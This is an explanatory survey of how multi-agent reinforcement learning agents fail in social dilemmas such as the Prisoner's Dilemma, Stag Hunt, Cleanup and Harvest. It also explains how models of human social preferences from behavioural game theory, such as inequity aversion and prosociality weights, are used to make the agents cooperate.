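# Prosocial and cooperative agents in social dilemmas: behavioural game theory as a prior for learning agents

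## What is a social dilemma, and why do self-interested learning agents fail in it?

A social dilemma is a situation in which each party gains by acting selfishly, but all do worse if everyone does so. For example, when fishing boats share one stock of fish, each boat earns more by catching more, but the stock collapses if they all do this. More than half a century of research in economics, psychology and biology has found that people often cooperate in these situations even when a purely selfish calculation predicts that they won't. Computer scientists encountered the same problem when they began to train several artificial agents in one environment by reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from rewards. Agents that pursue only their own reward usually end up in the outcome that is worse for everyone. Starting with work by Alexander Peysakhovich and Adam Lerer at Facebook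 AI Research in 2017, researchers have tried to make agents cooperate more as people do, by building in findings from behavioural game theory, the experimental study of how people play strategic games.

### Greed and fear in two-player games

The best-known social dilemma is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each receives 3 points, and if both defect, each receives 1. If only one defects, the defector receives 5 and the cooperator 0. DeepMind's *Understanding Agent Cooperation* retells the story behind the name, in which two suspects sit in separate cells and each can stay silent (cooperate) or testify against the other (defect).

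A *best response* is the choice that earns a player the most, given what the other player does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defection is the best response to a cooperator, because it earns 5 points instead of 3, and to a defector, because it earns 1 point instead of 0. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of choices that are best responses to each other, so neither player can gain by changing alone. The only equilibrium here is mutual defection, which gives each player 1 point, although mutual cooperation would give each of them 3.

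The two comparisons in that argument correspond to two motives for defecting, which Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) call greed and fear in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. Greed is present when exploiting a cooperator gives a higher payoff than cooperating with one. Fear is present when being exploited is worse than mutual defection. The Prisoner's Dilemma has both. The Stag Hunt has only fear. Two hunters can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone, so a player's only reason to defect is the risk that the other will not turn up. Chicken has only greed. Two drivers race towards each other, and each does best by staying on course while the other swerves, but a crash is the worst result for both.

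| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Defecting on a cooperator | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperating with a defector | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Greed | yes | no | yes |
| Fear | yes | yes | no |
| Equilibria (without randomising) | both defect | both cooperate; both defect | one cooperates, the other defects |

The Stag Hunt differs from the other two games because mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium, and the players only have to trust each other enough to reach it. Game theory alone does not determine which of the game's two equilibria they will reach. Definitions of a social dilemma differ on whether to include the Stag Hunt. The survey *Learning to Resolve Social Dilemmas* (Fatima, Jennings and Wooldridge, 2024) follows a broad definition that includes all three games, as do Leibo and colleagues. *Maintaining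 cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) excludes the Stag Hunt because it counts a game as a social dilemma only if the behaviour that maximises the players' total payoff is never an equilibrium.

### How a learning agent arrives at its behaviour

A reinforcement learning agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state. Its *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Its *value function* estimates how much reward the agent can expect from a given state onwards, with later rewards usually counting for less. In modern systems a neural network computes both.

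Many of the agents in this field learn by *policy gradient*. The agent acts, compares the reward that followed with what its value function had predicted, and adjusts the network's parameters θ roughly in proportion to

(reward that followed − predicted value) × ∇ log π(action | state),

where π is the policy and the second factor is the direction in parameter space that makes the chosen action more likely. Actions that turned out better than expected become more frequent, and actions that turned out worse become rarer. The rewards in this formula are the agent's own. Whatever its action did to anybody else does not enter, unless it comes back later as a change in the agent's own reward.

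Researchers commonly train agents for games with several players through *self-play*, in which an agent learns against copies of itself or against others that learn in the same way. A *selfish learner* is an agent that trains only on its own reward and treats the other agents as part of its environment. Self-play between selfish learners works well in contests such as board games, but social dilemmas are harder for it.

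### When cooperation takes many steps

In a matrix game such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player cooperates by choosing a single action, but cooperation outside the laboratory is seldom that simple. Hertz, Koster and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond the Matrix* that people make small choices, such as walking forward or opening a door, and that only the whole sequence amounts to cooperation or defection. There may be no single moment when a person chooses between the two.

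The formal setting is the *Markov game*, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a rule that gives the probability of the next state from the current state and everyone's actions, and a separate reward function for each player. A matrix game is the special case with one state. Leibo and colleagues define a *sequential social dilemma* as a Markov game in which cooperating and defecting are whole policies, and the payoffs from playing those policies against each other have the structure of a matrix-game dilemma.

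They tested the idea on two games. In Gathering, two agents collect apples and can hit each other with a beam that temporarily removes the victim from the game. Agents trained with plentiful apples or short removals learned peaceful policies, while those trained with scarce apples or long removals learned aggressive ones. They then played the policies against each other in every combination and entered the average scores in a two-by-two table. Most of the tables that qualified as social dilemmas were Prisoner's Dilemmas. In Wolfpack, where two wolves earn more by catching prey close together, the same procedure produced all three matrix games, depending on the settings.

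A payoff table doesn't show how hard each policy is to learn. Larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering, where the hard skill is aiming at a moving rival, and more cooperative in Wolfpack, where it is hunting together. An agent may therefore defect because defection earns more reward or because it never learned to cooperate, and these causes are easy to confuse in what follows.

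A payoff table becomes unwieldy with more than two players, so researchers draw a *Schelling diagram* instead, named after the economist Thomas Schelling. Its horizontal axis shows how many of the other players cooperate. One line plots the average payoff for cooperating, and another plots it for defecting. For the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the cooperator's line runs from 0 (the other player defects) to 3 (the other cooperates), and the defector's line runs from 1 to 5. The defector's line is higher at both ends, by a gap that represents fear on the left and greed on the right. The lines cross in the Stag Hunt, where defection is ahead only on the left, and in Chicken, where it is ahead only on the right.

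*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) uses this picture to define a social dilemma for any number of players. Each player must get a higher payoff when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects, and a higher payoff than a lone cooperator gets. The defector's line must also lie above the cooperator's at the left end, the right end, or both.

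### Coins, Cleanup and Harvest

Three games recur throughout this research. *Coins*, which Lerer and Peysakhovich introduced, is for two players on a five-by-five grid. Each player has a colour, and coins of either colour appear at random. Picking up any coin earns 1 point, but if the coin has the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. The joint score therefore rises by 1 when a player takes a coin of their own colour and falls by 1 when they take one of the other player's. If both players take every coin they can reach, the gains and losses roughly cancel and the joint score stays near zero.

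*Cleanup* is a public goods game, in which somebody has to give something up to provide a benefit that everyone shares. In Hughes and colleagues' version, five agents earn 1 point for each apple they eat in a field. Waste builds up in a separate body of water, and the more there is, the more slowly apples grow. Above a certain level of waste, no apples grow, and every episode starts just above that level. Agents can clear waste with a cleaning beam, but they earn no points for doing so.

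In *Harvest* (also "Commons Harvest"), by contrast, agents cooperate by holding back. The game is based on the commons game in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017). Apples are again worth 1 point each, and they regrow faster the more apples remain nearby. In the version of Hughes and colleagues, an empty spot regrows its apple with probability 0.05 per step if three or more apples are close, 0.02 if two are, 0.005 if one is, and never if none are. Whoever eats the last apple of a patch destroys the patch for the rest of the episode.

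To test whether these games meet the definition, researchers have to create cooperators and defectors, because nobody can work out on paper which policy counts as cooperative. Hughes and colleagues did this by altering the environment. They stopped some agents from picking apples in sparse areas of Harvest, and took the cleaning beam away from some agents in Cleanup. In *SocialJax* (2025), a fast reimplementation of these and other games, Guo, Shi and colleagues instead trained cooperators on a shared group reward and defectors on their individual rewards. Both groups found that the games they tested are dilemmas. Guo and colleagues found fear in Harvest, where one defector is enough to ruin an open field for everybody, and greed in Cleanup, where at least three agents must clean before apples grow and any further agent does better by eating. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) applied the method to new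 versions of Cleanup and Harvest using a language model in both roles, with one prompt telling it to care about the whole group and the other telling it to care only about its own score.

The shape of a Schelling diagram depends on the policies used to produce it. In Coins, Guo and colleagues found fear but no greed, since an agent whose partner cooperated did better by cooperating too. Lerer and Peysakhovich's scores show both motives, which makes the game a Prisoner's Dilemma. Two cooperators scored 68 points each and two defectors 2 each, but when a defector played a cooperator, the defector scored 109 and the cooperator −56. The two teams used different maps and trained their agents differently, so a Schelling diagram is best read as describing a game with a particular set of players.

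### What selfish learners do in these games

Selfish learners fail in all three. In Coins, Lerer and Peysakhovich trained 100 pairs by self-play on individual reward, and the agents converged on picking up coins of every colour. When an agent takes a coin of its partner's colour, the partner loses 2 points. That loss isn't part of the agent's own reward, so nothing in its training discourages taking the coin.

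Guo and colleagues trained agents in the three games with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, once on individual rewards and once on a common reward. The average return was 39 with individual rewards and 164 with the common reward in Coins, 67 and 420 in the open version of Harvest, and 0 and 970 in Cleanup. PPO is evidently able to learn much better behaviour in these games, so the low returns were due to the individual rewards rather than the algorithm.

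In Harvest, Perolat and colleagues trained groups of selfish learners over thousands of episodes and saw this failure develop. At first the agents moved at random and ate the apples they came across, which left plenty to regrow, and the group's total was close to the highest it would ever reach. Then each agent became better at harvesting, which left all of them worse off. From about episode 900 they stripped the field, and at the low point they collected less than half as many apples as when they had acted randomly. The total later recovered, but the agents had learned little restraint. They had learned to use a beam to knock each other out of the game for 25 steps at a time, so fewer were left to harvest. When the researchers disabled the beam, the harvest was much less sustainable. An agent trained alone did learn to harvest sustainably. It suffers the whole loss from overpicking a patch,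 whereas in a group most of that loss falls on others.

In Cleanup, learning can fail earlier, because agents may never discover that cleaning is worthwhile. An agent that leaves the field to clean the river gives up apples now, and the apples its cleaning makes possible grow later and elsewhere, where others can eat them. Hughes and colleagues distinguish two obstacles. The first is collective action, since a lone cleaner gains little unless others join in. The second is *temporal credit assignment*, the difficulty of linking an action to consequences that arrive much later. Their selfish agents, trained with an actor-critic method (a policy gradient with a learned value function), failed in both Cleanup and Harvest.

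Newer work finds the same failures. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2026), the total reward of independent actor-critic agents in Harvest rose steeply and then fell as they learned to deplete the apples. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) report in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* that plain PPO agents still rarely clean the river.

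### Why memory does not cure the problem

One possible reason these agents defect is that they cannot remember what the other player did. The board in Coins shows where the players and the coin are, but not who just took the other player's coin, so a policy that looks only at the board cannot reciprocate cooperation. Lerer and Peysakhovich note that agents cannot sustain cooperation in this game without memory.

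It is not sufficient, though, because memory adds cooperative equilibria without removing mutual defection. By the folk theorem, the Prisoner's Dilemma has infinitely many Nash equilibria when it is repeated indefinitely between players who remember the past. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017) singles out two of them: tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's previous move, and always defecting. If my partner will defect whatever I do, cooperating today lowers my payoff by a point and gains me nothing later, so I should defect too. The same reasoning applies to my partner, which makes mutual defection an equilibrium.

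Selfish learners also tend to end up in mutual defection. Early in training, a partner's moves hardly depend on earlier rounds. Against a partner that cooperates at random half the time, cooperating earns an average of 1.5 points per round and defecting earns 3. Both learners therefore drift towards defection before either learns to reward cooperation, and once both defect, they have little chance to learn it.

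Lerer and Peysakhovich tested this in one of the simplest possible settings. Their agents remembered only the last pair of moves, which is enough to play tit-for-tat and several other strategies that sustain cooperation. The agents started as though both had just cooperated, and games lasted about 20 rounds on average. They trained the agents by policy gradient and varied the payoff for defecting on a cooperator. Cooperation emerged reliably only when that payoff fell below the reward for mutual cooperation, which meant the game was no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma. They note that the other payoffs they tested are well within the range where people learn to cooperate in laboratory experiments.

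## What does behavioural game theory say about cooperation, and how can it serve as a prior?

Standard game theory works out what rational players would do and usually assumes that they care only about their own payoffs, so it doesn't explain why people cooperate where selfish learners defect. Camerer (1997), in *Progress in Behavioral Game Theory*, asked whether the theory is meant to describe actual choices, and found it remarkable how much work had largely ignored the question. Behavioural game theory aims to describe the choices people actually make. Its researchers have people play, for real money, a game for which the standard theory makes a clear prediction. If the prediction fails, they change an assumption about how players reason, learn, or value other people's payoffs.

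Research on cooperative agents has drawn mostly on the part of behavioural game theory that studies how people value others' payoffs. Camerer and Fehr, in *Measuring Social Norms and Preferences Using Experimental Games*, define social preferences as how people rank different allocations of material payoffs to themselves and others. A person with such preferences can still be rational, since they may be maximising something other than their own earnings. In an artificial agent, a social preference is a term in the objective that depends on what others gain.

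### What people do in the laboratory

The simplest test is the *dictator game*. One person receives a sum of money and decides how much to give to an anonymous stranger, who has no say. A selfish dictator would keep everything, and many people do, but on average dictators give away roughly a quarter of the money.

In the *ultimatum game*, a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money, and if the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. A selfish responder would accept any positive amount, so a selfish proposer who expects this would offer next to nothing. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, summarise experiments from many countries in which the vast majority of offers were between 40 and 50 percent, almost none were below 20 percent, and responders frequently rejected low offers, even when the stakes were rather high. In some small-scale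 societies, however, proposers offered around 15 percent and responders accepted nearly every offer.

Generosity alone can't explain the rejections. A responder who turns down 20 percent loses that money and makes the proposer lose four times as much. Someone who valued the proposer's payoff would have one more reason to accept. Responders who reject must either dislike the inequality or want to punish the proposer for it.

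Public goods experiments test cooperation in groups under the same conflict of interest as in Cleanup. *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics* (Rabin, 1993) cites a survey of one-shot experiments in which a selfish player would contribute almost nothing. In most of them, people contributed between 40 and 60 percent of the amount that would have been best for the group. Rabin adds that people become much less willing to contribute if they think others are not doing their share.

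Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) measured this willingness directly in *Are people conditionally cooperative?* They put 44 students in Zurich into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens to keep or invest in a common project. Each token invested paid 0.4 tokens to every group member, including the investor, so the investor lost 0.6 tokens while the group as a whole gained 0.6. Each member ended with 20 tokens if everyone kept theirs and 32 if everyone invested them all.

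The students first chose an unconditional contribution. They then filled in a table showing how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20. In each group, one randomly chosen member contributed according to their table, and the other three contributed the amounts they had first chosen. Any entry in the table could therefore cost a student real money. Each group played only once, so nobody could profit from building a reputation.

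Half of the students (22) were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more. Only four matched the others exactly, and most of the rest gave somewhat less. Thirteen students entered zero in every row. Six students roughly matched the others up to about 10 tokens, then gave less and less as the others gave more. The remaining three fitted none of these patterns.

This mixture may explain why contributions decline in almost all public goods experiments with several rounds. For example, suppose three players in a group of four each match the average of the others' previous contributions, and the fourth never contributes. If the three begin by contributing 10 tokens each, they give 6.7 in the next round, then 4.4, then 3.0. In the experiment, most conditional cooperators gave less than the others did, which would speed up the decline. Fischbacher and colleagues call the explanation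 tentative because it assumes that people's tables stay the same as they gain experience. They conclude that stable contributions are very unlikely among anonymous players, even though conditional cooperators are in the majority. Fehr and Schmidt cite evidence that cooperation remains stable when players can pay to punish free riders.

### Models of how people value others' payoffs

Economists and psychologists have written these motives down as utility functions. In the formulas below, x is a player's own payoff and y is the other player's.

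The simplest is a weighted sum:

U = (1 − s)x + sy,

where s is the prosociality weight. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, use this formula and call an agent selfish at s = 0, fully prosocial at 0.5 and selfless at 1. They mostly avoid weights above 0.5. Up to that point an agent gives up some of its own payoff only if the other player gains more than it loses.

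A weighted sum can explain giving but not conditional cooperation. In the Zurich game, an extra token is worth 0.4 to each of the others however much they have contributed, so a player with a fixed weight has the same reason to give in every row of the table. *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* makes this objection to models of altruism and of "warm glow", the pleasure people take in the act of giving.

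Psychologists often express the weights as an angle, called *social value orientation* (SVO). The usual utility is x cos θ + y sin θ, so 0° is selfish, 45° gives both payoffs equal weight, and 90° is purely altruistic. *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) builds SVO into learning agents differently. It computes the angle of the rewards the players actually received, arctan(y/x), where y is the average reward of the others. The agent's utility is its own reward minus a penalty proportional to the gap between this angle and its SVO. An agent with an SVO of 45° therefore aims for equal rewards, whereas with the usual utility it would aim for the largest total.

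Inequity aversion makes the comparison between payoffs explicit. For two players, Fehr and Schmidt propose

U = x − α max(y − x, 0) − β max(x − y, 0).

The weight α applies when the player is behind and β when the player is ahead. With more players, the formula averages these losses over all the others. Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead (β ≤ α), and that 0 ≤ β < 1. At β = 0.5, a person who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player. At β = 1, they would throw a dollar away to reduce their lead, which Fehr and Schmidt consider implausible. They set no upper limit on α. Someone with α = 4 who is behind would pay a dollar to take $1.25 away from the player ahead of them.

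The formula explains why responders reject low offers. A responder who accepts a share z below one half gets a utility of z − α(1 − 2z), and rejecting gives 0, so the responder rejects any share below α/(1 + 2α). The cut-off is one third for α = 1 and 44 percent for α = 4.

The model also produces conditional cooperation. If the other three students in the Zurich game all give the same amount, a student who gives one token less gains 0.6 tokens but moves one token ahead of each of them. For a student with β above 0.6, this isn't worth it. Giving more than the others costs money and leaves the student with less than they have, so the best choice is to match them. The model does less well in the dictator game, where it predicts that people with β above 0.5 give half and everyone else gives nothing. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge that some dictators' choices don't fit a linear formula.

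Charness and Rabin published a more general model in 2002. It is also a weighted sum, but the weight on the other player's payoff is ρ when the player is ahead and σ when the player is behind, and it falls by θ if the other player has misbehaved. The model reduces to the simple weighted sum if ρ and σ both equal s, and to inequity aversion if ρ = β and σ = −α. In the second case, σ is negative because someone who dislikes being behind puts a negative weight on the payoff of the person ahead.

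The models make different predictions when helping someone increases inequality. Suppose you have $5 and can raise another person's payoff from $5 to $10 at no cost to yourself. An inequity-averse person refuses, while a person with a positive σ agrees. Charness and Rabin found that people cared more about raising payoffs, especially those of the worst-off, than about reducing inequality.

These models judge mainly the payoffs, but people also care about why someone acted as they did. Rabin illustrates this with two people who want to go to the same event, although he prefers the opera and she prefers boxing. If he thinks that she chose boxing because she expected him there, he has no reason for resentment and goes to boxing too. If he thinks that she chose boxing while expecting him at the opera, she is giving up her own enjoyment to spoil his, and he may stay at the opera to hurt her in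 return. Her action is the same in both cases, but his best response is different. No utility function that depends only on the players' actions can produce both responses, so Rabin's model includes beliefs:

U = x + k′(1 + k).

Here k is the player's kindness to the other, and k′ is how kind the player believes the other is being. To calculate kindness, Rabin takes the payoff a player gives the other, subtracts a fair payoff, and divides by the difference between the most and the least the player could have given. The fair payoff is halfway between the other's highest and lowest payoffs, leaving out outcomes that could be better for one player without being worse for the other. Being kind raises the player's utility when k′ is positive and lowers it when k′ is negative.

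Rabin's model covers only two players who move at the same time. Armin Falk and Urs Fischbacher's *A Theory of Reciprocity* (2006) covers games in which players take turns. For each move, the model multiplies how kindly the other player has treated the player by how much the player's response changes the other's payoff. The player's utility is their own payoff plus the sum of these products times a reciprocity weight. Kindness depends on whether the player ends up with more or less than the other, and it counts fully only if the other intended the result.

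### The Prisoner's Dilemma with social preferences

A utility function turns one game into another. Following interdependence theory in social psychology, McKee and colleagues call the payoffs set by the rules the *given matrix* and a player's valuations of the same outcomes the *effective matrix*. The table shows the Prisoner's Dilemma from the previous section with its given payoffs, as valued by a player with s = 0.5, and as valued by an inequity-averse player with α = β = 0.6.

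| | Given payoffs | Prosocial (s = 0.5) | Inequity-averse (α = β = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Defecting on a cooperator | 5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cooperating with a defector | 0 | 2.5 | −3 |
| Greed | yes | no | no |
| Fear | yes | no | yes |
| Equilibria if both players are alike | both defect | both cooperate | both cooperate; both defect |

For a prosocial player, defecting on a cooperator is worth 5(1 − s), which is less than the 3 points for mutual cooperation when s is above 0.4. Cooperating with a defector is worth 5s, which is more than the 1 point for mutual defection when s is above 0.2. Cooperation is therefore the better choice against any partner when s is above 0.4. Between 0.2 and 0.4, the player still does better by defecting on a cooperator (greed) but no longer by defecting on a defector (fear), so the game is Chicken.

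For an inequity-averse player, defecting on a cooperator is worth 5 − 5β, so greed disappears when β is above 0.4. Fear remains at every value of α and β, because cooperating with a defector is worth −5α, which is never better than the 1 from mutual defection. When β is between 0.4 and 0.8, the game is a Stag Hunt, and mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. Above 0.8, both equilibria remain, but exploiting a cooperator becomes worse than mutual defection.

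The prosocial player in the table cooperates whatever it expects its partner to do, so a selfish partner can take 5 points every round and leave it with 0. The inequity-averse player defects against such a partner, but it cooperates only if it expects its partner to cooperate with a probability of at least 80 percent, or about 92 percent if α is 2 instead of 0.6. An untrained agent moves at random, so the inequity-averse player does better by defecting against it. Two inequity-averse learners can therefore still end up in mutual defection, although mutual cooperation would be stable for them if they reached it.

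The result also depends on how researchers implement a preference. In the usual form, a player with an SVO of 45° has the same preferences as the prosocial player in the table. In McKee and colleagues' form, the same SVO subtracts an equal penalty from both unequal outcomes, which produces a Stag Hunt if the penalty is between 2 and 4 points.

In Rabin's model, the size of the stakes matters too. Cooperating in this game always has a kindness of ½ and defecting −½. With a partner who cooperates and expects cooperation, the kindness term adds 0.75 to a player's utility for cooperating and 0.25 for defecting. Defecting earns 2 more points, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium only if a point is worth at most a quarter of a unit of utility. Mutual defection is an equilibrium at any stakes.

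### What "prior" means for a learning agent

Researchers who build cooperative agents usually use "prior" to mean an *inductive bias*, which is anything about a learner that makes some behaviours easier to reach than others. They seldom mean a Bayesian prior, which is a probability distribution over hypotheses that an observer updates as evidence comes in. Peysakhovich and Lerer use "priors" for neural network architectures, which have brought great progress in computer vision, and call for a search for architectures that work well for agents that learn together. The abstract of *Cooperative AI*, a 2019 talk at ICTP, proposes solving complex social dilemmas by giving deep reinforcement learning agents "appropriate inductive biases". Findings about people can inform a learning agent's reward, the form of its strategy, its model of the partner, and the mix of agents it trains with.

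Researchers can also build the prior into the reward by training an agent on one of the utility functions above instead of its own payoff, as Hughes and colleagues did with inequity aversion. Unlike a Bayesian prior, a term in the reward doesn't lose influence as evidence accumulates. An agent with s = 0.5 still values its partner's reward after its partner has exploited it for a million episodes. The agent still has to learn how to cooperate, which is hard in games like Cleanup.

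Researchers can also fix the form of a strategy and let the agent learn the details. Lerer and Peysakhovich design agents that begin by cooperating and respond when a partner exploits them, much as conditional cooperators do. This approach can be combined with a social preference by defining cooperation as the behaviour that maximises Fehr and Schmidt's utility instead of the total payoff.

An agent can start with a prior, in the strict Bayesian sense, about how its partner behaves. Suppose it expects to meet conditional cooperators and free riders in the Zurich proportions of 22 to 13. Suppose also that conditional cooperators return cooperation 90 percent of the time and free riders 10 percent. If the partner returns cooperation once, the probability that it is a conditional cooperator rises from 63 to 94 percent. If it defects, the probability falls to 16 percent. An agent can also assume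 that its partner is still learning, and take into account how its own moves will change what the partner learns.

McKee and colleagues train populations of 30 agents and draw five at a time to play an episode. In some populations, they draw each agent's social value orientation (SVO) at random from a range around a chosen average. Each agent in these populations has to learn a policy that works with both more and less generous partners, so its behaviour depends on their preferences as well as its own.

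Researchers build such agents with two aims. One is to explain human cooperation. Hughes and colleagues want to explain how individual behaviour leads to cooperation in whole societies, and note that earlier models of inequity aversion apply only to matrix games. The other aim is to build agents that cooperate well. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2018), in *Towards AI that can solve social dilemmas*, consider this important because social dilemmas are so common in economic and social life. According to the ICTP abstract, the approach makes progress on both aims.

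The two aims need different evidence. An agent meant to explain human cooperation should have preferences like those of real people, whose estimated weights vary between individuals and games. It should also fail where people fail, for example by contributing less over time in an anonymous group. An agent built to cooperate well can have weights that no human has, as long as it does well with the partners it meets.

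## When does it help an agent to care about its partner's reward?

In a Stag Hunt, selfish learners can fail to reach the good outcome, where both hunt the stag, even though it is an equilibrium. Peysakhovich and Lerer consider a designer who controls only one agent and wants it to earn as much reward as possible with a partner that is a selfish learner. They propose training the designer's agent on a weighted sum of both agents' rewards. Earlier work had shown that hunting the stag becomes more likely when both agents maximise their joint reward. Peysakhovich and Lerer ask whether changing one agent is enough, and whether that agent would earn more reward as a result.

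### Two equilibria and the threshold between them

In their *generalised Stag Hunt*, a player gets h if both hunt, g if it hunts alone, c if it forages while the other hunts, and m if both forage.

| | The other hunts | The other forages |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt | h | g |
| Forage | c | m |

The payoffs must satisfy h > c ≥ m > g. Nobody gains by leaving a joint hunt (h > c) or by hunting alone (m > g), so mutual hunting and mutual foraging are both equilibria. A forager loses nothing if the other player hunts (c ≥ m), so only hunters take a risk.

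Mutual hunting is *payoff-dominant*, meaning both players earn more there than in the other equilibrium. *Risk dominance* compares what a player would lose by departing alone from each equilibrium. Under the definition in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang, 2026), hunting is risk-dominant in a symmetric game if h − c is greater than m − g. Peysakhovich and Lerer's first experiments use a game with h = 2 and c = m = 1, and vary g. At g = −2, a player would lose 1 by departing alone from mutual hunting and 3 by departing alone from mutual foraging, so foraging is risk-dominant although it pays half as much.

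Peysakhovich and Lerer use a simple model to see which equilibrium learners will reach. Each agent has a belief p, the probability it assigns to its partner hunting. It chooses the better action given p, then raises or lowers p according to what its partner did. If both agents start with a high enough p, they both hunt, which raises p further, and they keep hunting. If both start with p too low, the same process leads them to forage. An equilibrium's *basin of attraction* is the set of starting points that lead to it.

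How confident an agent has to be depends on its prosociality weight s. Hunting gives it an expected utility of

ph + (1 − p)[(1 − s)g + sc],

because if the partner forages, the agent gets g and the partner gets c. Foraging gives it

p[(1 − s)c + sg] + (1 − p)m.

The agent hunts if the first expression is at least as large as the second, which is true when p is at least

p* = [m − (1 − s)g − sc] / (h + m − c − g).

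At g = −2, the threshold is 3/4 = 0.75 for a selfish agent and 1.5/4 = 0.375 for an agent with s = 0.5. The selfish agent hunts only if it is fairly sure its partner will too, while the prosocial agent can hunt even when it thinks its partner is more likely to forage.

In a symmetric game, an equilibrium is risk-dominant if it has the larger basin of attraction, so hunting is risk-dominant when a selfish player's threshold is below one half. (A footnote in Peysakhovich and Lerer's paper reverses this condition.) At s = 0.5, the threshold is below one half in every generalised Stag Hunt. An agent with equal weights values both mismatched outcomes at (c + g)/2, so against a partner that tosses a coin, it only has to compare h with m, and h is larger.

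### Why one prosocial agent can be enough

Peysakhovich and Lerer's Theorem 1 has two parts. The basin of mutual hunting grows as either player's s increases. There is also a critical weight, above 0 and at most 1, such that if either player reaches it, the pair will end up hunting from any starting beliefs strictly between 0 and 1. Setting p* to zero gives this weight:

s* = (m − g) / (c − g).

An agent with this weight never does worse by hunting, whatever its partner does. Its selfish partner sees it hunt repeatedly and becomes more confident that it will hunt again. Once that belief passes the partner's own threshold, the partner hunts too because h is greater than c, even though it still cares only about its own reward.

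The guarantee can require a large weight on the partner's reward, though. When c = m, as in the example, s* is 1, so the agent would have to ignore its own reward. A weight of 0.5 makes cooperation more likely but does not guarantee it. In the Stag Hunt from the first section, where h = 4, c = 3, m = 1 and g = 0, a weight of one third is enough to guarantee it.

A corollary extends the theorem to symmetric games with more than two actions. It requires that the only pure-strategy equilibria are those in which both players choose the same action, and that the game restricted to any two actions is a generalised Stag Hunt. Both players then rank the equilibria in the same order, and one sufficiently prosocial player can lead the pair to the best one.

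To estimate how much a weight of 0.5 might help, suppose each agent changes its probability of hunting in proportion to how much better hunting is than foraging, given what its partner currently does. The pair then ends up hunting if the sum of their starting probabilities exceeds the sum of their thresholds. At g = −2, the starting probabilities must add up to more than 1.5 for two selfish agents, 1.125 if one is prosocial, and 0.75 if both are. The table gives the chance that the pair ends up hunting when each starting probability is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1.

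| Payoff for hunting alone (g) | −2 | −6 | −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of a selfish agent | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Threshold at s = 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Chance of hunting, both selfish | 13% | 3% | 1% |
| Chance of hunting, one prosocial | 38% | 24% | 20% |
| Chance of hunting, both prosocial | 72% | 62% | 58% |

Neural networks also reach mutual hunting less often as the risk grows. In *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021) trained selfish agents on these three games with deep Q-networks, which learn to estimate the value of each action. Of the 1,024 runs per game, 25.4 percent ended in mutual hunting at g = −2, 8.6 percent at g = −6, and none at g = −10. In *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021) proved that selfish policy-gradient learners that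 start at random reach mutual hunting with probability at most 1 − p*², which is 44 percent at g = −2.

Peysakhovich and Lerer trained pairs of agents by policy gradient with zero, one or two prosocial agents (s = 0.5) and varied g. Two selfish agents did badly, and a harsher penalty for hunting alone made hunting rarer. One prosocial agent helped almost as much as two, which is more than we would expect from the calculation above. How much prosociality helps depends on the learning rule as well as the payoffs.

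### Larger groups

With more than two players, the effect of prosocial agents depends on who plays whom. Peysakhovich and Lerer placed five agents on a network, where each chose one action per round and played it against all its neighbours. On a star network, where four outer agents are connected only to a central one, making just the central agent prosocial greatly increased the chance that the whole group would hunt. On a fully connected network, a single prosocial agent had little influence, and sometimes even many did not help.

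The thresholds suggest why. An outer agent on the star plays only with the centre, so it can safely hunt as long as the centre does. On the fully connected network, a selfish agent at g = −2 needs three of its four neighbours to hunt, so one prosocial neighbour is not enough. Wang and colleagues' selfish agents also did worse in larger groups. At g = −6, everyone hunted in 7.8 percent of runs with three fully connected players and 5.1 percent with four.

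Prosociality failed altogether in the *weak-link game*. Five players each choose an effort from 0 to 5, and the lowest effort determines how well the project goes. A player's payoff is

A × (lowest effort in the group) − (own effort),

where A is a multiplier. Any effort level is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it, and the best equilibrium is the one where everyone chooses 5. Peysakhovich and Lerer found that groups coordinated poorly on that equilibrium even when all five agents were prosocial and the multiplier was high. (A prosocial agent here combined its own reward with the group's average.)

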